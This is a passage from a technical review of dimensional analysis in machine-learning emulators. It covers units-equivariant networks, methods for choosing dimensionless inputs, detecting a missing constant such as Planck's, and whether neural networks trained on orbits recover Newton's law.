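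For the double pendulum, Villar and colleagues again used a neural network that computes the energy. They trained it on 30,000 simulated pendulums, with masses, spring stiffnesses, natural lengths and the strength of gravity drawn at random between 1 and 2. They compared two versions with the same number of weights and the same training settings. One received 32 ordinary inputs, such as masses, their inverses and scalar products. The other received 32 dimensionless inputs, such as $m_1/m_2$ and $m_1g/(k_1L_1)$, and a final step restored the units of energy.

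Each test followed the motion of 500 pendulums over 60 time steps. The error at each step was the size of the difference between the predicted and true states, divided by the sum of the two states' sizes. If the two states are about equally large, an error of 0.0055 means they differ by about 1%, and an error of 0.37 means they differ by more than 70%.

| Test data | Error with ordinary inputs | Error with dimensionless inputs |
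|---|---|---|
| Drawn in the same way as the training data | 0.0055 ± 0.0030 | 0.0061 ± 0.0024 |
| The same pendulums, with all quantities involving mass rescaled | 0.3669 ± 0.0050 | 0.0089 ± 0.0034 |
| Masses, stiffnesses and lengths drawn between 1 and 5 | 0.1885 ± 0.0031 | 0.0435 ± 0.0047 |

The ranges are standard deviations over ten repetitions. The two networks did about equally well on data similar to the training data, so the usual held-out test would have given no reason to prefer the dimensionless one.

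In the test with rescaled masses, Villar and colleagues multiplied the inputs whose units contain kilograms (the masses, spring stiffnesses and starting momenta) by a random factor between 3 and 7, drawn once for each double pendulum. All the masses were then between 3 and 14, outside the training range, and the network with ordinary inputs failed badly.

The dimensionless network, though, receives the same inputs as it did for the original pendulum. Making both masses five times larger does not change $m_1/m_2$, and $m_1g/(k_1L_1)$ also stays the same because the stiffness grows by the same factor. The network therefore returns the same number, which the final step multiplies by five. The predicted positions are unchanged and the momenta are five times larger, which is correct. Rescaling the masses this way is like describing the original pendulum with a smaller unit of mass.

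The network's error still rose from 0.0061 to 0.0089, but only because of how Villar and colleagues measured it. Their formula combines positions and momenta in one sum even though they have different units, which breaks the rule about units built into the network. Errors in the momenta therefore count for more when the momenta are larger.

The test with wider ranges is harder because the parameters vary independently, which can also take the dimensionless inputs outside their training ranges. In training, $m_1/m_2$ ranged from 0.5 to 2, but in this test it could range from 0.2 to 5. The stretch $mg/(kL)$ ranged from 0.25 to 4 in training and could range from 0.04 to 10 in this test if gravity kept its original range.

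But the dimensionless network had to extrapolate much less than the ordinary one. A parameter drawn between 1 and 5 has a one-in-four chance of being in the training range. The chance that all six masses, stiffnesses and lengths are in range is therefore about one in 4,000, so the 500 test pendulums probably included none that met this condition. The ratios of the two masses, the two stiffnesses and the two lengths are all within their training ranges for about 37% of test pendulums. This helps to explain why the dimensionless network's error was less than a quarter of the ordinary network's, although it was still seven times larger than on data like its training data.

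### Vegetation in a dry climate

The third experiment uses a model of plants in dry regions, where vegetation often grows in bands. Its three equations describe surface water, soil water and plant density. Rain adds surface water, which soaks into the soil faster where plants grow, and the plants use the soil water to grow and spread. Villar and colleagues varied the model's parameters by up to 50% in either direction and tried to predict the average plant density after 200 days. They trained on 1,000 simulations and tested on 100, leaving out cases where all the plants died.

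The model has 16 parameters, including those that control the simulation itself, and four base units: litres, grams, days and metres. That leaves 12 dimensionless combinations. A litre is a volume, so one could express it in cubic metres and count only three units. Villar and colleagues kept litres separate because the model never converts amounts of water into distances along the ground. This choice depends on the user's physical judgement, and it makes the method more powerful because each additional independent unit removes an input.

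They used linear regression instead of a neural network. The ordinary version had 33 terms, made up of the parameters, their inverses and a constant, while the dimensionless version had 25, made up of the 12 combinations, their inverses and a constant. The mean squared error fell from 26.3 to 12.6 $\mathrm{g^2\,m^{-4}}$, which means the typical error fell from 5.1 to 3.5 grams of plants per square metre.

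The improvement may not have come from removing the units. Each term in the ordinary regression contains one parameter, whereas each dimensionless term combines up to four by multiplication and division. A linear fit can't form ratios from its inputs, so ratios that still had units might also have improved it. Comparing the two kinds of ratio would have shown whether removing the units mattered.

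### Why the theorems about symmetry don't apply directly

Elesedy and Zaidi proved in 2021 that averaging any fitted model's predictions over all rotations gives a rotationally symmetric model whose expected error is no larger than the original's. The proof assumes that the true relationship has the same symmetry and that the data are equally likely to appear in every orientation.

Changes of scale don't satisfy the second assumption, because a scale factor can be any positive number and no probability distribution weights all scales equally. Real data always have some typical size, whereas angles can be spread evenly over all directions.

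In an example from Villar and colleagues, $xy$ is dimensionless and $x/y$ is not. The natural equivalent of averaging over all scales would keep any $xy$ term in a fitted model and delete any $x/y$ term. For rotations, the deleted part is always uncorrelated with the part that remains, so removing it can only help. But here the product of the two terms is $x^2$, which is positive on average for any real data. The terms are therefore correlated, and deleting the $x/y$ term could make the predictions worse.

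They recover a version of the theorem for complex numbers, where rotations can replace changes in scale, but most measured quantities are real numbers. Their method never deletes terms from a fitted model, because it fits only dimensionless functions. The case for the method therefore rests on its smaller number of inputs, the overlap between training and test data, and the experiments.

### What a physicist can read in the pendulum emulator

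A physicist can understand the inputs and the final factor of the double-pendulum emulator. The inputs are quantities such as the ratio of the masses and the stretch of a spring relative to its length, and the final factor is a known energy. The physicist can also say, without running the emulator, how its predictions will respond to a change of units. This is intrinsic understanding, and it matches established physics.

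Between its inputs and outputs, the network is as opaque as the ordinary version, because it has as many weights and they have no more physical meaning. A ranking of its inputs by importance would also be hard to interpret, because the inputs are redundant. If we ignore the pendulum's overall orientation, 18 numbers describe its parameters and starting state, and eliminating the three units of measurement leaves 15 independent combinations. The network receives 32, including some quantities together with their inverses, so it can spread its dependence on one physical quantity over several inputs in many different ways.

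The choice of combinations is also partly arbitrary. *AI Buckingham* (2026) points out that infinitely many dimensionless combinations are equally valid under the theorem, but some can be much easier to interpret than others. In the vegetation model, the algorithm found the rate at which plants die divided by the rate at which water soaks in, which an ecologist would understand immediately. It also found a combination of the soaking rate, the rainfall, a saturation constant and the conversion of water into plant matter, which is much harder to put into words.

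By contrast, a physicist can read the whole formula for the single pendulum. Each term corresponds to a known part of the energy, and a coefficient of 0.4 where there should be 0.5 would be an obvious mistake. The formula also makes clear what happens far outside the training data. It is readable because it has only a few simple terms. The restriction to dimensionless inputs can't explain its readability, because Villar and colleagues used the same restriction for the network.

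None of these experiments tested whether anyone understood an emulator better or found a fault by looking inside it. They measured only accuracy.

Meaningful inputs could still help a careful user, who can calculate $mg/(kL)$ for a new pendulum and compare it with the training range. A value of 10 would mean the spring is far slacker than any in the training data. The same check on the raw parameters would be much less useful, since it would also reject pendulums that differ from the training examples only in scale. Villar and colleagues report average errors for the test with wider ranges, so we don't know how many of the bad predictions checking $mg/(kL)$ would have caught.

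In that test, the emulator's predictions scaled perfectly with the units but were much less accurate than on familiar data. A user who relied only on the scaling guarantee would have missed all of these errors.

### Emulators from 2025 and 2026

Several recent emulators have the same overall design, removing units before the network and restoring them afterwards. *Decision-Aware Evaluation of Physics-Informed Surrogates* (2026) describes an emulator of the force on a cellular structure as it deforms. The network receives ratios, such as wall thickness relative to cell size, and predicts a dimensionless force. Multiplying this by the material's strength and the structure's area converts it to a force with units. *LaPON* (2025), an emulator for fluid flow, has similar steps, which its developers say make training more stable and predictions more robust. They suggest leaving out the last step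 during training, because restoring the units can make the training signal too weak.

The idea also works for scales unrelated to physical units. *Amortized Inference for Correlated Discrete Choice Models via Equivariant Neural Networks* (2026) emulates a model of how people choose between options. Multiplying the value of every option by the same factor doesn't change the choices, so the emulator first rescales its inputs to a standard size. According to the paper, the smaller range of possible inputs speeds up learning and improves predictions for new cases.

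*Neural Dimensional Analysis* (Kim, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) extends consistency to the inside of the network, where the method of Villar and colleagues imposes none. It assigns each internal quantity a "neural unit", which specifies how that quantity changes when other parts of the network are rescaled, and allows additions only between quantities with matching units. In the paper's tests on language models, this made training stable over a sixteenfold range of learning rates, with accuracy under normal conditions similar to that of good existing designs. But a consistent neural unit doesn't make an internal number represent a physical quantity such as mass or energy, so the method makes networks more robust without making them easier to explain in physical terms.

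Tarrus and Gisbert come closest to replacing the opaque part. They keep the dimensionless inputs and the final factor, but use a sum of sines and cosines instead of a neural network, so every coefficient is visible. On a thermal radiation problem with 30 training points, their formula explained 99.9996% of the variation in the data, while a network with the same dimensionless input explained 99.0%. At least for a smooth function of one input, they didn't have to give up accuracy to get an explicit formula.

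Using the units also reduced the amount of data needed in a test on a simple pendulum. Dimensional analysis shows that the pendulum's period is proportional to the square root of its length. A fit that used this fact explained 99.8% of the variation with five different lengths. A fit that estimated the power from the data explained 31% with 12 lengths and gave a power of 0.80 instead of 0.5. It needed about 60 lengths to match the constrained fit. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the benefit, because the unconstrained fit also set aside some of its few data points to choose the power.

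Their hardest case was a double pendulum with rigid rods. For every pair of starting angles, they emulated how quickly two almost identical starting states move apart, which is a measure of chaos. In each of their data sets, the lengths and gravity were the same for every pendulum, so the factor with the units was constant and the case mainly tested the sines and cosines. With frequencies up to 20, the formula explained 93% of the variation, and the largest errors were along the boundaries between regular and chaotic motion. Adding many more frequencies improved the fit to the training data but worsened the fit to new data.

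That formula has 1,681 coefficients, which anyone can inspect. The coefficients and the map of chaos suggested that reversing both starting angles made almost no difference, so Tarrus and Gisbert removed every term that broke this symmetry. That left 841 coefficients and practically the same accuracy. The finding agrees with known physics, since reversing both angles gives the mirror image of the pendulum, and a physicist could have built in the symmetry from the start. The remaining 841 coefficients still don't explain why some starting angles lead to chaos and others don't.

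## Choosing dimensionless quantities for fluid flow, and missing one in black-body radiation

The pendulum and vegetation emulators could have used many other sets of dimensionless inputs, because products and powers of dimensionless quantities are also dimensionless. A scientist can't choose between these sets from units alone, and the choice affects what people can learn by inspecting the finished emulator.

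### Two descriptions of one pipe

Suppose an engineer wants to predict the friction in a water pipe from five quantities: the water's density $\rho$, viscosity $\mu$ and speed $U$, the pipe's diameter $D$, and the height $\epsilon$ of the bumps on its inner wall. They involve three independent units, which leaves two independent dimensionless combinations. Engineers usually choose

$$\mathrm{Re}=\frac{\rho U D}{\mu}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\epsilon}{D}$$

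The first is the Reynolds number, which compares the fluid's inertia with its viscosity and indicates whether the flow will be smooth or turbulent. The second is the relative roughness. The engineer could also use $\rho U\epsilon/\mu$ and $\epsilon/D$. For water moving at one metre per second through a pipe 10 centimetres wide with bumps 0.1 millimetres high, the usual pair is about 100,000 and 0.001, and the other pair is about 100 and 0.001. Dividing 100 by 0.001 gives the Reynolds number, so the two pairs contain the same information. *Automated dimensional analysis for PDEs* (2026) calls such sets equivalent because they span the same space of dimensionless quantities.

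They aren't equally easy to interpret, though. In slow, smooth flow, friction depends only on the Reynolds number. A network trained on the usual pair could predict friction without using the roughness, whereas one trained on the other pair would need both inputs to compute the Reynolds number. If a scientist ranked the inputs by importance, roughness would look irrelevant in the first network and essential in the second, even if both made identical predictions.

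### Reading exponents from a network's weights

Bakarji, Callaham and colleagues (2022), in *Dimensionally Consistent Learning with Buckingham Pi*, proposed choosing the set that best predicts the data. The first layer of their network, BuckiNet, takes the logarithm of each input $p_i$, multiplies it by a weight $a_i$, adds the results and takes the exponential of the sum:

$$\exp(a_1\ln p_1+a_2\ln p_2+\dots)=p_1^{a_1}\,p_2^{a_2}\cdots$$

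The weights of this layer are therefore exponents. If the inputs were density, speed, diameter and viscosity, and the weights were 1, 1, 1 and −1, a reader could tell from the weights that the layer computed the Reynolds number. The remaining layers are an ordinary network that predicts the output from these products.

During training, one penalty discourages products whose units don't cancel, and two others favour small exponents and few inputs. Because a penalty doesn't force the units to cancel exactly, the products are only approximately dimensionless, and BuckiNet lacks the exact guarantee that the pendulum emulator has.

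Bakarji and colleagues tested the network on a bead that slides along a wire hoop while the hoop spins about a vertical axis. They simulated 3,000 cases with different masses, radii, amounts of friction and spin rates. The network learned these exponents, scaled so that the radius has an exponent of one:

| Product | Mass $m$ | Radius $R$ | Friction $b$ | Gravity $g$ | Spin rate $\omega$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
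| First | 0.001 | 1.000 | 0.000 | −0.997 | 1.990 |
| Second | 1.991 | 1.000 | −1.990 | 0.998 | 0.002 |

With the exponents rounded to whole numbers, the products are $R\omega^2/g$ and $m^2gR/b^2$, which also appear in the textbook analysis. The first measures the effect of the spin relative to gravity, and when it exceeds one, the bead can settle away from the bottom of the hoop. The second measures inertia relative to friction. Here a physicist can interpret weights that the network learned, whereas in the pendulum emulator a physicist could understand only the inputs and the final factor.

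The exponent of gravity came from the units rather than the data. The researchers didn't vary gravity, so the simulations contained no information about its exponent. But if a product contains $R\omega^2$ and neither mass nor friction, only dividing by $g$ makes it dimensionless.

The same thing happened in a test on fluid flowing along a flat plate, where they used a smooth curve-fitting method instead of the network. From 100 points in one simulated flow, they obtained $y\,U^{0.51}/(x^{0.49}\nu^{0.51})$, where $x$ is the distance along the plate, $y$ the distance from it, $U$ the speed of the fluid far from the plate and $\nu$ its viscosity divided by its density. In the exact theory, all three decimal exponents are 0.5. Speed and viscosity were the same at every point, so the data determined only the ratio of the exponents of $x$ and $y$, and the need for the units to cancel determined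 the rest.

The hoop test also shows that the products found can depend on the network settings and the method. With some settings, BuckiNet returned one of the two products multiplied by a power of $mg/(\omega b)$, which is also dimensionless. Bakarji and colleagues got the textbook products consistently only after tuning the settings over many trials. Another of their methods, which searches for the bead's equation of motion, found a different but equivalent pair: the inverse of the second product, and the first product divided by the second.

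They work from the hypothesis that the most predictive products are the most physically meaningful. They also accept that the best products for a flexible network may be completely different from the classical ones. A scientist studying a new system would have no textbook to show which of these readings to prefer.

### Simple numbers and noisy data

Scientists usually prefer exponents such as 1 or ½ to 0.987, and *A Tutorial on Dimensionless Learning* (Gan and Xie, 2025) builds that preference into training. The network forms products from a basic set of dimensionless combinations, so the products are always dimensionless, and it learns a coefficient for each combination. A penalty proportional to each coefficient's distance from the nearest multiple of 0.5 pushes the coefficients towards values such as 0, 0.5 and 1. A coefficient of zero removes that combination from the product.

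They tested this on invented data with seven inputs and four units, which give three basic combinations. The output depended on the product of the first two combinations, so the correct coefficients were (1, 1, 0). But (2, 2, 0) works equally well, because the rest of the network can undo the squaring of the product. Repeated training runs without the penalty gave answers scattered along the line of equivalent solutions, while runs with the penalty gave answers clustered at (−1, −1, 0), (−0.5, −0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0), which all represent the correct relationship.

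To test the effect of noise, Gan and Xie added between 0% and 20% noise to the data and trained 20 networks at each level. The coefficients stayed close to the correct direction at 1% or 2% noise and scattered widely above 10%. At 12%, a strong penalty brought them back together near the correct direction. At 20%, even a strong penalty left two groups of coefficients, one accurate and one wrong. They suggest discarding networks that fit the data poorly, which in this test separated the accurate group from the wrong one.

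The wrong answers at 20% noise had also moved towards simple numbers, so a simple coefficient isn't evidence that a network has found the right law. Simple coefficients don't always give simple exponents. In this example the basic combinations contained decimals, and the correct product raised the seven inputs to the powers 0.524, 0.435, 1.510, 0.711, 0.337, −0.383 and 0. To get readable exponents, the user must first rewrite the basic combinations with whole numbers, which the tutorial also describes.

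When the output depends on two products, the choice of coefficients is even less constrained. Gan and Xie generated data from products with coefficients (1, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1), and the learned coefficients were spread over the whole plane containing these two directions. The simplest description of that plane uses (1, 0, 0.5) and (0, −1, 0.5), and their fit gave 0.458 and 0.499 for the two values of 0.5. They could therefore identify the plane quite accurately from the data, but not a particular pair of directions within it.

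*The Algebra of Units* (2026) first finds the space of valid combinations, then searches it for those with whole-number exponents, to recover named quantities such as the Reynolds number. This makes the result easier to recognise, but the preference for familiar names comes from the scientist.

### The best prediction any model could make

Yuan and Lozano-Durán (2025), in *Dimensionless learning based on information*, rank dimensionless quantities without choosing a model first. They use mutual information, a measure of how much the inputs reveal about the output. If its value is $I$, then for any model

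$$\text{prediction error}\ \ge\ c\,e^{-I}$$

where $c$ depends on the output and on how one measures the error. The factor $e^{-I}$ runs from 1, when the inputs reveal nothing, to 0, when an exact prediction is possible.

They tested the method on data generated from a standard formula for friction in rough pipes, and it found the relative roughness and the inverse of the Reynolds number. The lowest possible error was 40% with roughness alone, 20% with the Reynolds number alone and almost zero with both. The method also separated very rough flow, where roughness alone nearly determines the friction, from flow that requires both quantities. This ranking matched what engineers already knew about the two regimes.

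Even so, the method can't determine which complete set is right. Its error limit stays the same when a one-to-one transformation replaces the inputs with equivalent ones, so the engineer's alternative pair would also bring the limit almost to zero. The method can rank single quantities and show how many are needed, but physicists have to decide which complete set is easiest to understand.

Knowing how many dimensionless inputs are needed can be very useful. For the heat flowing into a rough wall in supersonic flow, Yuan and Lozano-Durán found that two inputs brought the lowest possible error down to 8%, although dimensional analysis alone would have allowed seven inputs. A network with these two inputs and 781 adjustable parameters had an efficiency of 98%, meaning that the lowest possible error was 98% of its actual error. A network of similar size with four inputs that were less suitable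 had an efficiency of 82%. *General-purpose Data-driven Wall Model for Low-speed Flows Part I* (2025) uses the same method to choose inputs for a model of flow near walls.

Yuan and Lozano-Durán also compared their method with BuckiNet. For the speed of supersonic flow near a wall, the lowest possible error was 12% with the quantities their method chose and 50% with BuckiNet's. Their method chooses quantities to minimise this error, so the comparison favours it. It also relies on estimating mutual information, which takes a lot of data when there are many inputs.

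All of these methods start from a list of inputs written by a person. If the list omits something that varies and affects the output, the error limit stays above zero. *Cause-and-effect approach to turbulence forecasting* (2025) notes that a more complex model can't lower this limit. A missing constant is different because it has the same value in every example. Gan and Xie say that no existing method solves the problem of selecting inputs, which still depends on human expertise.

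### Black-body radiation without Planck's constant

Villar and colleagues use black-body radiation to illustrate the problem. A black body is an idealised object that absorbs all the light falling on it, and the spectrum of the light it emits depends only on its temperature. Around 1900, Max Planck was trying to explain measurements of this emitted light at many wavelengths and temperatures.

Suppose a scientist applies the units-equivariant method with four inputs: the wavelength $\lambda$, the temperature $T$, the speed of light $c$, and Boltzmann's constant $k$, which relates temperature to energy. They involve four independent units (kilograms, metres, seconds and kelvins), so no dimensionless combination exists. A network would have nothing to receive except a constant. The only possible formula for the intensity is

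$$B=C\,\frac{c\,k\,T}{\lambda^4}$$

where $C$ is a pure number. With $C=2$ this is the Rayleigh–Jeans law, which is very accurate at long wavelengths but predicts far too much light at short ones. Planck's law contains a fifth quantity, Planck's constant $h$:

$$B=\frac{2hc^2}{\lambda^5}\,\frac{1}{e^x-1},\qquad x=\frac{hc}{\lambda kT}$$

Now there is one dimensionless input, $x$. Dividing the Rayleigh–Jeans prediction by Planck's gives $(e^x-1)/x$, so we can calculate how much the omission matters. At 5,800 kelvins, roughly the temperature of the Sun's surface, the results are:

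| Wavelength | $x$ | Rayleigh–Jeans prediction compared with Planck's law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 0.0025 | 0.1% too high |
| 10 micrometres | 0.25 | 13% too high |
| 1 micrometre | 2.5 | 4.4 times too high |
| 500 nanometres (green light) | 5.0 | 29 times too high |

Changing $C$ doesn't solve the problem. A scientist could reduce $C$ until the formula matched the intensity of green light at 5,800 kelvins, but the formula would then predict that this intensity falls by 31% if the body cools to 4,000 kelvins. Planck's law gives a fall of 89%.

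Villar and colleagues state that their method fails here. Tarrus and Gisbert avoided this problem when they emulated thermal radiation because they included $h$ in their list of quantities from the start.

### Detecting that something is missing

The failure shows that the list of inputs is incomplete. In *Towards fully covariant machine learning*, Villar, Hogg and colleagues (2023) used it to look for the missing constant. They compared three models on noisy samples from Planck's law. The first, which obeyed the rule about units and had only the four original inputs, couldn't reproduce the data. The second could also add one constant with units of its own, and it fitted well. The third was an ordinary network that received wavelength and temperature as plain numbers. It was less accurate than the second, and its design didn't require it to account for the units.

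The added constant had the units of $ck/h^2$. The search allowed each base unit a power of only −1, 0 or 1, so it couldn't return $h$, which involves square metres. It found a value about 1.7 times that of $ck/h^2$. The units are more reliable than the value, since a network can compensate for a wrong numerical factor in its input. But the units aren't unique, because a constant with the units of $hc/k$ would also have completed the list. The experiment shows that a constant with units is missing, but not which one physicists should regard as fundamental.

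In the same paper, Villar and colleagues left gravity out of an emulator of the springy double pendulum and let the model learn an unknown vector. The learned direction was within 0.00016 radians (about a hundredth of a degree) of the true direction of gravity.

In statistics, a lurking variable is an influential quantity that an analysis omits. Statisticians usually look for one by plotting a model's errors, but this doesn't work if the quantity never changes. *Lurking Variable Detection via Dimensional Analysis* (del Rosario, Lee and Iaccarino, 2017) gives the example of Osborne Reynolds, who in 1883 measured the flow through pipes of different diameters but the same material. His results lay close to a single curve when he plotted them against what we now call the Reynolds number. He didn't realise that roughness also mattered until he turned to another engineer's pipes, which were made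 of various materials.

Checking units could have revealed the problem earlier. If a pipe's diameter doubles and the water's speed halves, the Reynolds number stays the same. A suitable dimensionless measure of friction should stay the same too, unless something is missing from the list of inputs. In turbulent flow it can change, because the bumps on the pipe's wall are now half as large relative to its diameter. The test del Rosario and colleagues developed applies this idea at randomly chosen input values, checking whether the output's sensitivities to the inputs balance for each base unit. An imbalance only in length, for example, points to a missing length.

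They mention simulation programs whose code outsiders can't inspect as one possible use. The test should suit emulator builders, who can usually choose which simulations to run. But the test can't detect a missing quantity that is itself dimensionless, such as an angle. It also fails if the known quantities the researcher keeps fixed already cover every base unit.

### Physical constants and numerical settings in a simulation

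Someone building an emulator is in a better position than Planck was, because every constant the simulation uses is in its code or input files, where a careful reader can find it. But the output also depends on numerical settings that describe the calculation rather than nature. Many of these settings have units, and they are easy to overlook because they don't appear in the theory.

The vegetation model's simulation, for example, divides a patch of land 200 metres wide into cells two metres wide and advances in steps of 0.005 days. Villar and colleagues included these settings and the total time among the inputs, and six of their 12 dimensionless combinations contain at least one of them.

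One combination of settings determines whether the simulation works at all. If surface water spreads at a rate $D_u$, the time step is $\delta t$ and the cells have width $\delta l$, the default values give

$$\frac{D_u\,\delta t}{\delta l^2}=\frac{100\times0.005}{2^2}=0.125$$

The simple time-stepping method used here becomes unstable when this number exceeds about 0.25. Halving the cell width without shortening the time step would raise it to 0.5 and make the simulation's output meaningless. An emulator that receives neither the cell width nor the time step would make the same prediction as before.

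The simulated vegetation may also depend partly on the grid, though this is less obvious. With the default values, plants spread at 0.1 square metres per day and die at a rate of 0.25 per day, so they spread about 0.6 metres in a typical lifetime of four days, which is less than a third of a cell. Villar and colleagues kept the settings fixed and didn't test this.

If every training run uses the same cells, an ordinary network can absorb their effect into its weights. The held-out runs also use the same cells, so the emulator passes the test. The omission shows up only when someone compares the emulator's predictions with a finer simulation or real vegetation.

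Leaving out the cell width and the other settings is easier to detect if the emulator is restricted to dimensionless inputs. Without those settings, it must predict the same dimensionless result when every physical length in the landscape is doubled. The simulation may give a different result, because its cells are still two metres wide. If it does, and the training data include landscapes of both sizes, the emulator can't match the results for both.

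The contradiction is easier to notice when the emulator has fewer inputs left. In the black-body case none remain, so the misfit is enormous. Without its four settings, the vegetation emulator would still have eight dimensionless inputs, and a flexible network could use them to reproduce part of the settings' effect. The rest might look like ordinary prediction error. The range of the data also matters. A scientist who measured a black body at 5,800 kelvins only at wavelengths of a millimetre or more would have to detect an error of 0.1% or less to notice that $h$ was missing.

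Researchers can check for a missing input by training two emulators on the same runs, one restricted by units and one not. On familiar data, the two double-pendulum emulators were about equally accurate, as one would expect if the list of inputs was complete. If the unrestricted emulator were much more accurate, the inputs might lack a quantity with units, although the restricted emulator might instead be poorly trained. The comparison can't reveal a missing setting that has no units, such as the relative error at which an equation solver stops.

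## Planetary orbits predicted with and without Newton's law inside the model

Restricting a network to dimensionless inputs doesn't reveal how it calculates its output, and for most problems nobody knows what that calculation should contain. Planetary motion is an exception because physicists know that a planet's path follows from the force of gravity on it. Researchers can therefore train a network to predict orbits and then check whether its internal calculation includes that force.

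A network could also predict orbits without computing a force. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet moves around the Sun in an ellipse. Someone who knows the size, shape and orientation of the ellipse, and where the planet was on a given date, can calculate its later positions from geometry alone. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of force,

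$$F=\frac{G\,m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the two bodies, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. Dividing the force by the planet's mass gives its acceleration, and a computer can then follow the orbit by updating the velocity and position in many short steps. For a single planet and a much heavier star, both methods give the same positions. Newton's law also works when a third body pulls on the planet, in which case the path is no longer exactly an ellipse.

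Accurate predictions therefore don't show which method a network uses, and they may not even show which force is acting. Yuan and Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, compare gravity with a spring-like pull that grows in proportion to distance. If the two pulls are equally strong at a distance of one unit, a body circling at that distance follows exactly the same path under both, so nobody could identify the force even from an endless, perfect recording of the orbit. The paths would differ if the body were released from rest at a distance of two units, where the spring-like pull is eight times stronger than gravity.

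### A network with a slot for each force

*Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues, 2022) describes a model with Newton's method built in, which leaves only the force law for the network to learn. The network is a graph network, which represents a system as objects and the connections between them. The objects were 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and every moon heavier than $10^{18}$ kilograms), with a connection for each of the 465 pairs.

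For each pair, a small neural network takes the displacement between the two bodies and one adjustable number per body, and returns a vector. The rest of the calculation is fixed. The vector acts on one body and its exact opposite acts on the other, as Newton's third law requires. The program then adds up the vectors acting on each body and divides the sum by that body's adjustable number:

$$a_i=\frac{1}{v_i}\sum_{j\neq i} f(v_i,v_j,r_{ij})$$

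In Newton's second law, acceleration is total force divided by mass. If the predicted accelerations $a_i$ are right, the vector $f$ acts as a force and the number $v_i$ as a mass. Lemos and colleagues didn't give the network any masses, but they fixed the Sun's number at 1 to set the scale, because doubling all the forces and masses would leave the accelerations unchanged.

The data came from NASA's HORIZONS system and covered January 1980 to January 2013 in 30-minute steps. The first 30 years, about one orbit of Saturn, were used for training and the last three for validation. HORIZONS calculates positions with gravitational models that astronomers have fitted to observations, so the network in effect emulated a very accurate simulation. During training, Lemos and colleagues rotated the whole solar system at random. This encouraged the network to treat all directions alike but didn't guarantee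 it, whereas the scalar products in the pendulum emulator did.

On the validation data, the squared relative error in the accelerations averaged about 0.2%, which corresponds to a typical error of 4% or 5%. Orbits calculated from these accelerations stayed close to the true ones for several months, then drifted away. The masses were off by 9.1% on average.

Lemos and colleagues then used symbolic regression to find a formula that reproduced the vector $f$. From 500 examples, the program tried more than 100 million combinations of addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and scored each by how much accuracy it gained for its added complexity. The formula with the best score had the form of Newton's law. When they replaced the small neural network with this formula and refitted the masses, the average mass error fell to 1.6%. The formula also predicted orbits better than the network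 it came from, and with the refitted masses it did as well as Newton's law with the true masses.

The formula also explains why some masses remained poorly known. A body's own mass cancels out of its acceleration, so it can be inferred only from the motion of other bodies. Mercury and Venus have no moons to reveal their masses, and small moons such as Phoebe barely affect the motion of other bodies. The bodies with the least gravitational influence had the largest mass errors, and this pattern became clearer after the second fit. In this case, understanding the model helps a scientist decide which of its results to trust, which they could not tell from the network's accuracy in predicting accelerations.

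Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) introduced the method in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* and tested it on simulated particles with known forces. They found that having a slot for the force doesn't guarantee that the model will learn the true force there. When the vector for each pair had 100 components, its main components bore almost no relation to the true force. For an inverse-square force in two dimensions, the R² was 0.004. R² is the share of the variation in a quantity that a fit explains, so 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Limiting the vector to two components raised the R² to 0.993, and penalising unnecessary components raised it to 0.990. But the penalty failed for electrically charged particles, giving an R² of 0.004, while the two-component limit gave 0.947.

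The slot also makes the search for a formula practical. Cranmer and colleagues give the example of a law made of two nested parts, each of which could be any of a billion formulas. Searching for both together would mean trying $10^{18}$ combinations, but if a network has already learned the parts separately, two searches of a billion formulas each are enough.

Lemos and colleagues acknowledge that they could recover the law only because they had supplied so much of the physics. Their design assumed that forces act between pairs, add up, are equal and opposite, and produce acceleration in inverse proportion to mass. It left open how the force depends on distance and on the two masses. Building in this much physics is reasonable for an emulator, whose builders already know the theory behind the simulation, but the result doesn't show that a network without these assumptions would compute a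 force at all.

### Accurate orbits and nonsensical forces

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested a transformer without Newton's laws in its design. A transformer, the kind of network behind chatbots, takes a sequence and predicts the next item. Their sequences were the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems, recorded every week or every six months. Each system had up to ten planets and a star between half and five times as heavy as the Sun. The transformer had 109 million weights, and they trained it on 20 billion items.

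The model predicted orbits in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999. Its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that repeats the planet's last position when predicting one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller when predicting a hundred steps ahead.

Vafa and colleagues examined the transformer's inductive bias to find out whether it had also learned Newtonian mechanics. In Newton's theory, the future of a star and one planet in two dimensions depends only on six numbers, which give the two masses and the planet's relative position and velocity. A model that had learned the theory should use these numbers when it generalises from a few examples of a new task.

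Their inductive-bias probe starts with 100 data sets of 100 examples each. In each data set, the output to predict is a different weighted sum of the six numbers. They fine-tuned (trained further) a separate copy of the transformer on each data set, then had all 100 copies make predictions for the same new inputs. If the copies generalise from the state, each copy should make nearly the same prediction for two inputs with nearly the same state, but usually not for inputs with very different states.

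For comparison, Vafa and colleagues fitted simple models, which they call oracles, that received the six numbers directly. They grouped pairs of inputs by how far apart the oracle's predictions were and measured how far apart the transformer's predictions were in each group. The two distances would match if the transformer generalised like the oracle, but they matched poorly. The transformer often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

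They also fine-tuned the transformer to predict the force itself. In the first test, they used the orbits of the eight planets in our solar system and supplied the true force at 1% of the points. The predicted forces at the other points were poor. In the second, they trained it on the strength of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems and applied symbolic regression to its predictions. They repeated the regression on five random samples and got five different formulas. One was

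$$F\propto\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$$

which doesn't depend on the distance or on the other mass. An oracle with access to the true state led to Newton's law in all five samples, so the procedure can find the law when the predictions are good. A transformer trained only on pairs of bodies with similar masses did no better, and its formula was $m_1/e^{r}$.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. I think the five formulas are weaker evidence than that conclusion needs. All five samples came from one fine-tuned network's predictions on one test set, and symbolic regression returns its best formula even when no simple formula fits. The disagreement among the formulas shows that the predictions didn't follow Newton's law, but it may be weak evidence about what the network computes instead.

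### Reading the force without retraining

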